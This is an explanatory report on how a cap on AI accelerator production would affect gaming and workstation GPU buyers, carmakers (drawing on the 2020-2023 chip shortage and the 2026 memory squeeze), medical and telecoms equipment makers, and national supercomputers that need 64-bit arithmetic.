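Whether gamers would gain or lose depends on how much of the lost computing AI firms tried to replace with gaming cards. If a cap removed a million of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, the same silicon would make about two million RTX 5090 chips, because each accelerator contains two dies about the size of the H100's. But a Blackwell accelerator performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, six times as many as an RTX 5090. Replacing all of the lost computing would therefore take six million gaming cards, nearly three times as many as the freed silicon could supply. If AI firms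 replaced a little over a third of it, they would use up all the freed silicon, and if they replaced more, gamers would be worse off than without the cap.

AI firms are unlikely to replace capped accelerators entirely with gaming cards. Six RTX 5090s draw about three times as much electricity as one Blackwell, and power for data centres is also scarce. The links between gaming cards are too slow for most large training runs, and Nvidia would have to change its licence or ignore breaches of it. AI firms are more likely to use the cards to run finished models of moderate size and keep their accelerators for training. The cap would then raise card prices and slow frontier AI less than intended.

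Aarne and Petrie are less worried. They expect states and major companies not to use consumer chips on a large scale, because inspectors and intelligence agencies would notice, and they doubt that enough cards exist for a stockpile to matter. But their argument concerns secret clusters that break an agreement. If a cap left gaming cards unrestricted, a cloud company could openly buy 100,000 of them, and dozens of companies doing the same could buy up the supply without any one of them building a frontier cluster.

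AI demand would probably fall on a narrower range of cards than cryptocurrency mining did. A mid-range card with 6 or 8 gigabytes of memory could mine Ethereum, but an AI model with 70 billion parameters needs about 35 gigabytes even in a compressed form. AI buyers would therefore want the RTX 5090 and other cards with a lot of memory first. Cheap cards would become scarcer if Nvidia moved wafers and GDDR7 memory from them to the expensive ones.

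Nvidia would have strong reasons to make that move. If a cap halved its data-centre revenue, it would lose about $54 billion a quarter, more than fourteen times its last reported quarterly gaming revenue. It would also have supplies to use up, because its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. If its suppliers let it switch from HBM to GDDR7, it could use those supplies in cheap gaming cards, but it would earn more from cards with more memory for AI buyers.

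An input cap would put gamers in a weak position even if no AI firm bought a gaming card, because Nvidia would have fewer 5 nm wafers and would give up the products that earn least per wafer. At list prices, those are its gaming cards. Even at $6,250 a card, a wafer of RTX 5090 chips would bring in only about $440,000, less than a third of what an H100 wafer earns. Reserving wafers for civilian buyers would help gamers only if the rule also covered how Nvidia divided its own supply.

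### Workstation cards and desktop AI machines

Professional buyers would probably feel a shift in AI demand before gamers did. Three RTX 5090s have the same 96 gigabytes of memory as one RTX PRO 6000. The three cost about $6,000 at list price, compared with $8,500 for the workstation card, but $12,000 at the May 2026 price. Buyers of the workstation card also avoid having to split a model across three cards, and Nvidia sells a version of it for servers. An architect or a medical imaging company that needs one for ordinary work would be competing with data centres to buy it.

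This competition may have started already. NVIDIA reported that revenue from professional graphics rose 56 percent in a year to $760 million in the quarter to October 2025. That quarter it began shipping DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI developers with 128 gigabytes of the same type of memory that phones use. It can hold larger models than any gaming card, but its memory is slower than GDDR7, so it runs models more slowly. AI firms would have little use for thousands of these machines, but they would suit researchers who couldn't rent accelerators.

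The DGX Station, a larger desktop machine, contains a Blackwell accelerator with HBM. A cap that defined AI chips by their HBM would cover the Station but exempt the Spark and the RTX PRO 6000, although the workstation card has more memory than an H100 and about half its 16-bit speed. A cap based on computing speed would be more likely to cover the RTX PRO 6000 and the RTX 5090, which uses the same chip.

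## What did the car chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 show, and would a cap repeat it?

The car chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 kept carmakers from building about 13 million vehicles, mostly because they couldn't get enough cheap chips made on mature nodes. A cap on AI accelerators would probably not cause another shortage like it, because the lines that make accelerators don't make those chips, but a cap on wafers of every kind could. Newer cars also contain advanced processors and a lot of memory, so a cap on leading-edge wafers or DRAM would hurt carmakers more now than it would have in 2021.

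### How the shortage arose

When the pandemic closed car plants in the spring of 2020, carmakers cut their chip orders sharply. Meanwhile, people working and studying at home were buying laptops and other electronics. Chipmakers gave the spare capacity to electronics firms, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn’t Over (Yet)* (2022).

US car output was back at its 2019 level by July 2020, but carmakers that resumed ordering chips had to wait behind electronics firms. Chip orders took three or four months to ship before the pandemic and a year or longer in 2021 and 2022, according to S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is mostly over for the auto industry* (2023). US car output fell below its 2019 level again in November 2020 and mostly stayed below it until August 2022.

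*Bottlenecks, Shortages, and Soaring Prices in the U.S. Economy* (Datta, Feiveson and colleagues, 2022), a note by Federal Reserve staff, found that global chip shipments were well above their pre-pandemic trend while carmakers ran short. Makers of household appliances and consumer electronics had drawn chips away from carmakers. The Cleveland Fed's *Semiconductor Shortages and Vehicle Production and Prices* (2021) shows the same split among American factories. By May 2021, computer and electronics makers were using more of their capacity than before the pandemic, while capacity use among makers of cars and other transport equipment was 6.7 percentage points below its 2019 average. In 2026, phone makers similarly ran short of memory although total DRAM output was growing.

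Several disruptions made the shortage worse. Unusually cold weather disrupted chip production in Texas in early 2021, and an earthquake in Japan preceded a fire at a plant owned by Renesas, a leading maker of car chips. Taiwan had a long drought, and chip plants need a lot of water. Covid lockdowns then closed factories in Malaysia. The supply of older types of chips was already vulnerable because chipmakers were struggling to buy the equipment to make them.

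Buyers also had very small stocks. The US government asked companies for data in September 2021, and more than 150 replied. The median buyer's stock of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022). With five days of stock, a factory stops if an overseas supplier closes for two or three weeks.

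That median comes from only 25 companies, as Knight (2022) points out in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*. It also covers 160 components that buyers had identified as the hardest to find, according to Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip*, so stocks of other chips were probably larger. But the car and medical device industries had even less than the median. Toyota, an exception among carmakers, had begun stockpiling important parts after an earlier disaster, and it kept building cars in 2021 better than some competitors did, according to Capital One's *Everything You Need to Know About the Semiconductor Car Chip Shortage*.

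### Over-ordering and hoarding

A shortage gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose two companies each need 50 chips and the chipmaker can produce 80. If it fills the same share of every order, each company gets 40. If one of them orders 100, the chipmaker can fill only 53 percent of each order, so that company gets 53 chips and the other gets 27. Once both companies do this, orders can double although neither needs more chips, and the chipmaker can't tell how much of the demand is real.

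Rebuilding stocks also adds to demand. A company that wants to go back from five days' supply to 40 has to buy an extra 35 days' supply, almost 10 percent of a year's use. If every buyer tried to do this within six months, demand would be about 19 percent higher for those months. That is at least as large as the whole increase that buyers reported to the Commerce Department, which was that they needed up to 17 percent more of the scarce chips in 2021 than in 2019.

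How much companies hoarded in 2021 is unclear. The Commerce Department found no evidence of hoarding, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days*. But companies answered the department's questions voluntarily, and few would have admitted to hoarding. The low stocks are better evidence against it, at least for the scarcest chips, because a successful hoarder would have had more than five days' supply. Over-ordering could still have been common, since a company can order twice what it needs and receive only half of its order.

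### Why a part worth a few dollars could stop a car

Chips are a small part of the cost of a car. They made up 1.3 percent of what American car and parts makers spent on inputs, according to FXStreet's *US: Implications of the semiconductor shortage on auto production* (2021). S&P Global Mobility put the average value of the chips in a car at $500 in 2020.

A car may have hundreds of different kinds of chip, and a plant needs every one of them to finish the car. If a car has 300 and each is in stock 99.9 percent of the time, the plant will have all 300 on about 74 percent of days. If each is in stock 99 percent of the time, it will have all 300 on only about 5 percent of days. These figures assume that chips run out independently, which they didn't in 2021, but they show how small gaps in supply can stop a production line.

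Carmakers could rarely switch to a different chip. Car chips must work at temperatures from −40°C to as much as 150°C and survive vibration, moisture and chemicals for more than a decade. A carmaker therefore tests each new chip before using it, which can take months. It has to do this separately for each product, each supplier and each of the supplier's factories. Engineers may also have to rewrite the software that runs on the chip.

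Paying more couldn't quickly end the shortage. A carmaker would gladly pay $500 for a $5 chip to save the sale of a $27,000 car, but American chip factories were already running at over 90 percent of capacity. A higher offer could only take chips from another buyer, and new wafers needed months in the factory. Many carmakers also buy finished parts, such as brake controllers, from suppliers that buy the chips themselves. The Commerce Department found that companies often didn't know where the chips they needed came from.

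Chipmakers may not have wanted to charge the highest price either. Datta and colleagues note that producers sometimes keep prices below the market-clearing level to protect long-term relationships or avoid accusations of price gouging. Buyers then wait instead of paying more. TSMC's rationing of advanced wafers in 2026 works in much the same way.

Carmakers were not important enough customers for chipmakers to serve them first. The car industry bought only about 8.6 percent of the world's chips by value in 2021, the Chicago Fed reports, and chipmakers earned far more from smartphones, according to Choo (2022) at S&P Global. Cars used most of the world's supply of some analog chips, which handle signals such as voltage and temperature, but those chips were cheap and earned their makers little.

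Carmakers adapted by leaving out features such as automatic stop-start and by giving their chips to the most profitable models. Favoring those models used up chips faster, because luxury cars contain more electronics and electric or hybrid cars need about twice as many chips as an average car.

### How many cars were lost?

Estimates differ mainly because analysts compared actual output with different things. The consulting firm AlixPartners published *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion*, a forecast, in September 2021, before the year was over. S&P Global Mobility looked back in July 2023, adding up the production cuts that carmakers had announced and comparing them with its own estimates of what they had planned to build. *Vehicle production unlikely to rebound in 2023*, from the British motoring magazine Autocar, gave slightly higher numbers. The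 Chicago Fed compared output with 2019, so its total includes plant closures in 2020 and shortages of other parts.

| Estimate | Period | Vehicles lost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlixPartners | 2021 | 7.7 million | Forecast of loss due to chips |
| S&P Global Mobility | 2021 | 9.5 million | Announced cuts against planned output |
| S&P Global Mobility | 2022 | 3 million | Announced cuts against planned output |
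| S&P Global Mobility | First half of 2023 | 0.5 million | Announced cuts against planned output |
| Autocar | 2021 | More than 10 million | Loss due to chips |
| Autocar | 2022 | About 3.5 million | Loss due to chips |
| Chicago Fed | 2020 to 2022 | More than 35 million | Output against 2019, all causes |

S&P Global Mobility's figures are the best guide to the effect of the chip shortage alone, because the firm could check what had happened. They may still be too low, since carmakers don't announce every car they fail to build.

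AlixPartners estimated the revenue lost in 2021 at $210 billion, or about $27,000 per vehicle. At that price, the 9.5 million vehicles that S&P Global Mobility estimated were lost would have sold for about $260 billion. All the chips in them, at $500 a car, would have cost less than $5 billion, and most of those chips weren't missing. The lost sales were therefore worth more than 50 times as much as the chips.

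Carmakers lost much less profit than revenue. In the spring of 2021, Ford and General Motors estimated that the shortage would reduce their earnings that year by about $1 billion to $2 billion. Carmakers had fewer cars to sell, but they raised prices and offered fewer discounts, and some made larger profits than before.

### What buyers paid

Used-car prices rose first and fastest. They increased by roughly 50 percent between January 2020 and December 2021, according to the Richmond Fed's *Supply Chain Disruptions, Inflation, and the Fed*. The Cleveland Fed estimated that used cars and trucks accounted for about a third of the monthly increase in US consumer prices in May 2021.

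New-car prices rose more slowly. Michael Havlin, writing for the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2023, found that American consumers paid 20.7 percent more for new vehicles in December 2022 than three years earlier, while manufacturers' prices had risen by only 7.9 percent. Dealers took much of the difference, as their average markup rose from 5 percent in 2019 to 13 percent in 2022. Havlin estimates that these higher markups caused 35 to 62 percent of the rise in new-vehicle prices.

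New vehicles make up 4.3 percent of the US consumer price index, so a 20.7 percent rise in their prices added about 0.9 percentage points to the total rise in consumer prices, which was 15.6 percent over the three years. The shortage didn't cause all of that, because government payments during the pandemic also encouraged people to buy cars. The USITC, a US trade agency, found that American vehicle sales in 2021 were still nearly 12 percent below 2019.

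Dealers could raise prices because they held the remaining cars. If a cap caused a shortage, the extra money would likewise go to whoever had stock and customers with no alternative, which might be a distributor or shop rather than the factory. Government data on chip prices would then miss much of the cost to consumers.

### How long recovery took

The shortage reduced car production from late 2020 to the middle of 2023. The worst quarter was the third of 2021, when carmakers lost production of 3.5 million vehicles. S&P Global Mobility judged in July 2023 that chips were no longer limiting production overall, although some types were still scarce.

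Forecasters misjudged the shortage throughout. AlixPartners' estimate of lost revenue for 2021 rose from $60.6 billion in January to $110 billion in May and $210 billion in September, according to International Business Times (2021). In July 2021 Cleveland Fed economists guessed that the shortage and its effect on new-car prices would fade within six to nine months, but new-car prices were still rising at the end of 2022. By October 2022 most forecasters had become too pessimistic and expected normal supply only in late 2024.

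New factories did little to end the shortage, because they take three to five years to build and most of the new money went into advanced chips. Capacity for mature chips grew about 2 percent a year, compared with more than 10 percent for the whole industry. Slower phone and PC sales helped more, and some chipmakers moved capacity back to car chips. Carmakers also learned to plan around the supply they could get.

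Carmakers got relief when a competing group of customers bought less, which gives some reason to hope that an accelerator cap would help other buyers. But phones, PCs and cars all used chips from mature nodes, so factories could shift capacity among these products more easily than they could convert a 3 nm line to car chips.

### Would a cap take chips away from cars?

The chips that carmakers lacked in 2021 were old designs. The Commerce Department found the worst shortages in three groups:

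- microcontrollers, the small processors that run a single function such as a window or a fuel pump, made on nodes from 40 to 250 nm;
- analog chips, made on nodes from 40 to 800 nm;
- optoelectronic chips, used in sensors and switches, made on nodes from 65 to 180 nm.

No AI accelerator uses any of these nodes. A cap on accelerators, or even on all leading-edge wafers, would not restrict the production lines for these chips, but a quota on semiconductors in general would. The PauseAI group's paper proposes "semiconductor production controls and quotas", which could cover these factories if a government read the phrase literally. Carmakers would then again compete with richer customers for a fixed number of wafers.

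Cars have changed since 2021, though. The Chicago Fed reports that the consulting firm Roland Berger estimates 95 percent of the chips in an average combustion car are mature, compared with about half in an advanced electric car. Some, but not all, of the electric car's other chips are leading-edge. Carmakers are replacing dozens of small controllers with a few powerful computers, and S&P Global Mobility expects the chips in an average car to be worth $1,400 by 2028.

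Driver-assistance processors, which interpret images from cameras and other sensors, are the most exposed because the best ones use leading-edge nodes. They would not need many wafers. If each of the about 86 million vehicles built in a year had a 200-square-millimetre processor, the industry would need about 285,000 wafers, or two-thirds of the N3 wafers that phones use in 2026. The real number is much lower, because most cars have nothing so large. Under an accelerator cap, carmakers could easily get that many wafers from the capacity that AI firms gave up, but under an input cap they would have to bid against AI firms and phone makers for a share of what was left.

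A cap on accelerators could also unintentionally cover driver-assistance chips, since they do the same kind of matrix arithmetic. Nvidia rates its Thor car processor at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a total processing performance of 8,000, about half an H100's, though nobody would choose it to train a frontier model.

Infotainment chips, which run the screens, maps and music, are closer to phone processors. Some use 3 nm or 5 nm lines, and MediaTek already makes car chips on N3. Carmakers could sell cars with slower screens for a while, as they sold cars without stop-start in 2021, but they could not sell cars without the cheap microcontroller that works the brakes. A shortage of advanced chips would therefore make cars less capable before it stopped production, unless a carmaker had moved brakes, steering and screens onto one central computer.

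### The memory squeeze reaches carmakers

Almost every new car contains memory chips. AI demand for DRAM and NAND began to affect carmakers in 2026, and Chinese makers of cars with many screens and sensors were among the worst hit, according to Huang's *AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed* (2026). Rising DRAM costs also led Chinese carmakers to reconsider their prices (DIGITIMES, *AI-driven DRAM surge hits EV costs, forcing Chinese automakers to rethink pricing*, 2026).

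The American electric carmaker Rivian has had similar trouble. It now spends much more time planning its memory purchases and is redesigning circuit boards to use less memory, according to UA.News' *Rivian CEO: AI boom complicates memory chip procurement*. Rivian also has to watch its supplies of capacitors and of a glass fibre used in circuit boards, because data centres buy both. A cap that slowed the building of data centres might therefore ease shortages of parts other than chips.

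So far, reports mostly describe higher costs and little lost output. Tata Motors said it was paying more for chips but had not lost any production (Das, 2026, *Indian auto companies face cost pressures amid AI-led chip shortage*). The Indian electric scooter maker Ather said memory was still expensive despite earlier hopes that prices would fall.

Carmakers can absorb high memory prices much more easily than phone makers can. If a car has $60 of memory and the price rises by 350 percent, as it did for phone makers, the extra $210 adds less than 1 percent to the cost of a $27,000 car. In the earlier example, a similar rise added about half the retail price to the cost of a cheap phone. Carmakers can therefore outbid makers of cheap phones for the same DRAM. DRAM is also easier for them to find than microcontrollers were in 2021, because several firms make similar memory chips, although a carmaker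 still has to test them.

Many carmakers have tried to secure supply in advance. General Motors and Ford have signed long-term agreements with Micron, and other carmakers are protecting themselves against shortages and changing how they buy (Huang 2026, *AI memory squeeze pushes automakers to shield supply chains*). Mahindra & Mahindra, the Indian car and tractor maker, said in May that it was buying memory aggressively from resellers to build up stocks, even at higher cost, and compared the situation to the pandemic. Stockpiling may be sensible for Mahindra, but it leaves less memory for other buyers.

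AI demand may now be reaching the basic chips that ran short in 2021. In November 2026 Stefan Tilger, interim chief executive of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, said suppliers were moving capacity from mature chips to data centres and his company was "totally oversubscribed", according to CNA's *Chipmakers warn AI demand is creating bottlenecks in automotive supply chain*. STMicroelectronics chief executive Jean-Marc Chery said some contract factories and packaging companies were giving up mainstream products. The German parts maker Aumovio expects its chip costs to "explode" in 2027, according to InsideEVs' *The AI Boom Is Creating A New Supply Chain Headache For Automakers*. Its interim finance chief said its suppliers could sell twice their capacity to data centres, whose owners hardly care about price.

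Saying this helps all three companies justify higher prices. Nexperia also has supply problems unrelated to AI. TSMC's C.C. Wei told investors in July that demand for most mature chips unrelated to AI was not especially strong. But TSMC makes few of the diodes and simple transistors that Nexperia sells, and the market may have tightened since July. If Tilger and Chery are right, an accelerator cap would help carmakers more than the difference between nodes suggests, because it would reduce orders for data-centre power chips and make mainstream customers more attractive to packaging companies again.

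### The Nexperia dispute

Carmakers ran short of chips again in late 2025 because of a Chinese export ban, not because of AI or a lack of factories. The ban affected Nexperia, which makes very simple chips in huge numbers and is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia to stop it from moving operations to China. China responded by temporarily banning exports of Nexperia chips packaged in the city of Dongguan, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

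The ban mattered so much because Nexperia relied heavily on one place for one production step. The head of its Chinese business told Yicai Global that about 70 percent of its shipments came from the Dongguan plant (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, and the shortage eased after both governments backed down.

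Nexperia is still split. Its Chinese arm started looking for other sources of transistor wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and has gradually rebuilt a supply chain in China. In November 2026 the Dutch side sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion. Wingtech rejects the claims and says court-appointed managers have discriminated against it, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

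A cap on AI chips could set off a dispute like this one. Governments would have to enforce it against companies and countries that wanted to make more accelerators, and a country that objected might stop exporting other goods in response. China makes or packages a large share of the world's simple chips, so carmakers would be an obvious target. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would reduce this risk because it requires both China and the United States to sign. A cap by the United States and its allies alone would be much riskier for carmakers, even if it didn't restrict chips made with older processes.

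Nexperia's case also shows that the harm from a political dispute can end faster than the harm from a lack of capacity. Carmakers ran short within weeks of the export ban, but the chips and the factories still existed, so supply improved once the governments reversed their decisions. No government could have ended the 2021 shortage that way, because there was too little capacity.

### Factory controllers, medical devices and telecoms equipment

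Makers of other long-lived equipment have many of the same problems as carmakers. The Commerce Department named medical devices, broadband and cars as the critical industries that used the scarcest chips.

Factory controllers, the rugged computers that run machines and assembly lines, contain mostly microcontrollers, analog chips and power chips from mature nodes, so a leading-edge cap would hardly affect them. A cap on all wafers would hurt their makers badly, because they sell the same design for many years and may have to retest it after changing a chip. Industrial customers also buy from Nexperia and STMicroelectronics, and would benefit from any relief if contract factories returned to mainstream products. Newer machines that inspect goods with cameras are more exposed, since some use the same graphics chips as gaming PCs.

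Medical devices vary more. An infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a set rate, needs a simple controller. A company that makes 50,000 pumps a year, each with one 10-square-millimetre controller, needs only about 17 of the 200-millimetre wafers that many older factories use. That order is far too small to interest a chipmaker in a shortage, but a tiny reserve of wafers would protect the company. Approval adds to the delay, because a manufacturer may need to show a regulator that a pump with a different chip is still safe.

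Medical scanners use chips closer to those in AI data centres. A modern MRI or CT machine uses powerful processors, often graphics cards, to turn measurements into images. Its maker could pay much more for a card, since a scanner can cost over a million dollars, but it might have to compete for cards with AI firms that were buying them up to get around a cap.

Telecoms equipment is the most exposed of the three. Home broadband routers use mature chips and ordinary DRAM, so the 2021 shortage affected them and they are vulnerable to the current memory shortage. Mobile base stations and the large switches in telephone networks also use advanced processors, and some networking chips need the same CoWoS packaging as accelerators. An accelerator cap would free capacity for these chips, especially because AI data centres also buy a lot of networking chips. A cap on leading-edge wafers or CoWoS without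 an exemption would hurt network operators, who are much smaller customers than the AI firms.

### What a cap would repeat

Any cap that caused a shortage would bring similar delays. In 2021, factories with a few days of stock stopped almost at once, but recovery took years, though some economists had expected it within months. A government could not count on lifting an input cap to undo the damage quickly, because chipmakers would need months to finish new wafers while buyers were also rebuilding their stocks.

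Hoarding would probably start before the cap took effect. Governments would have to negotiate the rule at least partly in public, which would give every buyer time to order extra chips. If all buyers wanted one more month of stock, they would add about 8 percent to a year's demand when factories were already full. Buyers with more cash would have an advantage. Small electronics makers are already contacting hundreds of brokers for memory and buying lots of as few as five chips on eBay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Electronics manufacturers set up memory 'war rooms'*. The Taiwanese firm Apacer has taken out loans so that it can pay as soon as chips become available, while Amazon, Apple and Microsoft can sign long-term agreements.

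Small buyers would also be in a weak position under a cap, as they were during the shortage, because a buyer's position depends more on the size of the order than on the importance of the product. Carmakers lost tens of thousands of dollars for each missing chip in 2021 and still had to wait. A hospital supplier that needs 17 wafers would do no better under an input cap unless the government reserved some supply for it or ordered factories to serve it first.

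An accelerator cap would not recreate the cause of the 2021 shortage. Carmakers ran short because electronics firms suddenly bought more chips, whereas a cap would reduce purchases by the largest and richest group of buyers. A cap would also be unlikely to coincide with a pandemic, a surge in government payments and a factory fire. Some carmakers have since signed contracts directly with chipmakers and qualified more than one supplier, so they should be better prepared for any shortage.

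The argument that AI money pays for everyone's factories is also much weaker for car chips than for phone processors. Chipmakers neglected mature nodes before the AI boom because the chips were cheap, and AI firms have paid for very little capacity there except for power chips. A cap would take little investment away from the lines that carmakers need. It might even increase investment there, if companies such as those Chery described went back to mainstream customers. They would return slowly if they had already sold the old equipment or converted the buildings, so a cap in 2027 would probably help the supply of car chips more than the same cap in 2030.

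## What would happen to national supercomputers?

A cap on AI chips would cover most national supercomputers, because eight of the ten fastest get most of their speed from accelerators. Governments could exempt them without using much of the capped supply. Replacing every machine on the main international ranking over five years would take roughly 1 percent of annual AI chip output if the cap halved production, or up to 10 percent with the newest designs. The harder problems are that chipmakers now design accelerators mainly for AI, and that some laboratories run weapons calculations they would not want foreign inspectors to see.

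### The fastest machines

Twice a year, the TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, a test called Linpack. Five machines reach one exaflop, or a billion billion operations per second. The top ten did not change between June and November 2026, according to TOP500 (2026).

The speed and power figures below come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The list gives processor cores, not chips, so the chip numbers are estimates. For example, El Capitan has 11.34 million cores, with 252 on each chip, which gives an estimated 45,000 chips.

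| Machine | Site | Main chip | Estimated chips | Exaflops | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | Shenzhen, China | LX2 (a CPU) | 45,400 | 2.20 | 42.2 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, US | AMD MI300A | 45,000 | 1.81 | 29.7 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | AMD MI250X | 38,400 | 1.35 | 24.6 |
| Aurora | Argonne, US | Intel GPU Max | 63,700 | 1.01 | 38.7 |
| JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | Nvidia GH200 | 23,500 | 1.00 | 15.8 |

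JUPITER's GH200 combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation, and 107 machines on the June list use GPUs of that generation. By November, 291 of the 500 machines had accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

The United States uses El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear warheads, so that it can judge whether ageing weapons still work without having to explode one. IT Brief New Zealand reports that researchers also use it to model earthquakes and tsunamis. Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER mostly serve civilian science, including climate models, fusion reactor design and the search for new materials and drugs.

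The US Department of Energy announced nine more machines in October 2025, all with accelerators:

- Lux, at Oak Ridge, has over 4,000 AMD MI355X chips and entered the November 2026 list in 14th place, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).
- Solstice and Equinox, at Argonne, will have 100,000 and 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*. Argonne is adding three smaller AI systems.
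- Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos, will use Nvidia's Rubin, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*.
- Discovery, due at Oak Ridge in 2028, will use AMD's MI430X, according to TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers*.

The American Institute of Physics reports that Mission will replace Crossroads, a CPU-only machine that Los Alamos uses for weapons calculations. The weapons laboratories are therefore becoming more dependent on AI chips.

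Europe has chosen AMD and the French firm Eviden to build an exascale machine called Alice Recoque, according to a DatacenterDynamics headline in Climateer Investing's *Top500 Supercomputers List, November 2025* (2025). In Japan, the research institute RIKEN is working with Fujitsu and Nvidia on a successor to its CPU-only Fugaku, planned for about 2030. The new machine will be the country's first flagship supercomputer with GPUs.

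### How much of a capped supply would they need?

National supercomputers have few chips compared with the AI industry. El Capitan's 45,000 chips equal 0.2 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. The four accelerator machines in the table have about 171,000 chips in total, or 0.8 percent.

Nvidia shipped computing power equal to 2.96 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5 percent of the total for the main suppliers, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Together, those suppliers therefore shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents that quarter, a rate of 18 million a year. A cap that halved this rate would leave 9 million a year.

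The needs of science are harder to estimate, because no one publishes a full inventory. One way is to count the H100s needed to match the whole TOP500 list. Eagle, a Microsoft cloud machine with about 14,400 H100s, scores 0.56 exaflops, or 39 trillion operations a second per chip. The 500 machines together score 19.57 exaflops, so matching them would take about 500,000 H100s. Over a five-year replacement cycle, that is 100,000 a year, or 1.1 percent of the halved output. At about 60 chips per wafer, the laboratories would need fewer than 2,000 wafers a year, less than TSMC ships in an hour, counting wafers of every kind.

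The AI machines that governments are now ordering would need more. A Blackwell B200 has about 2.25 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so Solstice's 100,000 chips would equal about 225,000 H100s. If the cap halved production, Solstice alone would take 2.5 percent of a year's output, more than twice what the entire list would need each year for replacements.

These shares are rough. TOP500 includes commercial machines owned by Microsoft, SoftBank and the oil company Eni, but it omits the clusters in China's national laboratories because their operators do not submit results, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*. The chip sales figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates and the least in those for Amazon's Trainium. Sales have also been growing about 2.5-fold a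 year, so a cap that halved a later year's output would still leave more chips for everyone than there are now.

### Why simulation needs 64-bit arithmetic

A 64-bit number (double precision, or FP64) holds about 16 significant decimal digits, and a 32-bit number holds about 7. Simulations need the extra digits because they add up very small changes over many steps. For example, a patch of air in a climate model might start at 300 kelvin and warm by 0.00001 degrees in each step. Near 300, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00003 apart, so the computer rounds each increase away and the air never warms. In 64-bit arithmetic, the air warms by the correct one degree over 100,000 steps.

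AI models tolerate rounding much better. Developers train them with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and run them with even shorter ones. Circuits that multiply long numbers take up far more silicon, so chip designers who sell mostly to AI firms have reason to leave them out. The figures in the table come from *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026), *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) and *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on recovering precision from AI chips. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

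| Chip | 64-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 34 | about 2,000 | 60 |
| Nvidia B200 | 40 | 4,500 | 110 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.3 | 5,000 | 3,800 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 17,500 | 530 |
| AMD MI355X | 79 | 5,000 | 60 |

(An H100 can exceed 34 on Linpack because it multiplies matrices faster than it does other 64-bit work.)

Nvidia almost eliminated 64-bit arithmetic from the B300, a version of Blackwell that it adapted for AI. This slows some scientific programs. Telescopes designed to photograph distant planets, for example, need a fast calculation to correct the shape of their mirrors. *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026) reports that this calculation runs much more slowly on a B300 than on a B200, although the B300 has more and faster memory.

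Rubin restored much of the lost speed but is no faster than an H100 in ordinary 64-bit work. Under a cap that measures computing power, a Rubin would count as nearly nine H100-equivalents but do only about one H100's worth of traditional simulation. If laboratories replaced their machines with 100,000 Rubins a year instead of 100,000 H100s, their share of the halved output would rise from 1.1 percent to almost 10 percent. Under a cap on the number of chips, a Rubin and an H100 would count the same.

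### Can AI chips imitate double precision?

Programmers can get 64-bit results from 8-bit circuits with a method called the Ozaki scheme. In the newer version, software scales the numbers to integers and finds their remainders after division by a dozen or more small divisors, such as 255 and 253. The chip multiplies only these remainders, and the software then finds the one answer that fits all the results. With divisors of 9 and 10, for example, 7 × 8 leaves remainders of 2 and 6, and 56 is the only whole number below 90 with those remainders.

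Nvidia added this kind of emulation to its mathematics library in October 2025 and advertises about 200 trillion emulated operations a second for Rubin, six times the chip's native speed. Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's computing centre, argues that 8-bit circuits can do most of the matrix work in scientific computing. He calculates that emulation could raise the maximum speed to about 135 trillion operations a second on a B300 and 473 trillion on Rubin. He also reports that the US Department of Energy regards emulation as its fallback for accurate science on AI chips.

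Świrydowicz and colleagues, who work at AMD, tested the method and were less hopeful, although it worked very well for large matrices. On a B300-generation chip, emulation multiplied two matrices of 32,768 rows at 74 trillion operations a second, compared with 1.1 trillion for the native circuits. But it was slower than native arithmetic on small matrices, and on AMD's chip it was faster only from about 4,096 rows. It could also nearly triple the memory a calculation needed, and it lost accuracy when the numbers in a matrix differed enormously in size.

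A more serious limit is that most simulations spend little time multiplying large matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues examined 11 scientific programs and benchmarks in areas such as reactor physics, fluid flow and molecular motion, and found only one that relied mainly on that operation. They estimate that emulation suits less than 10 percent of scientific computing.

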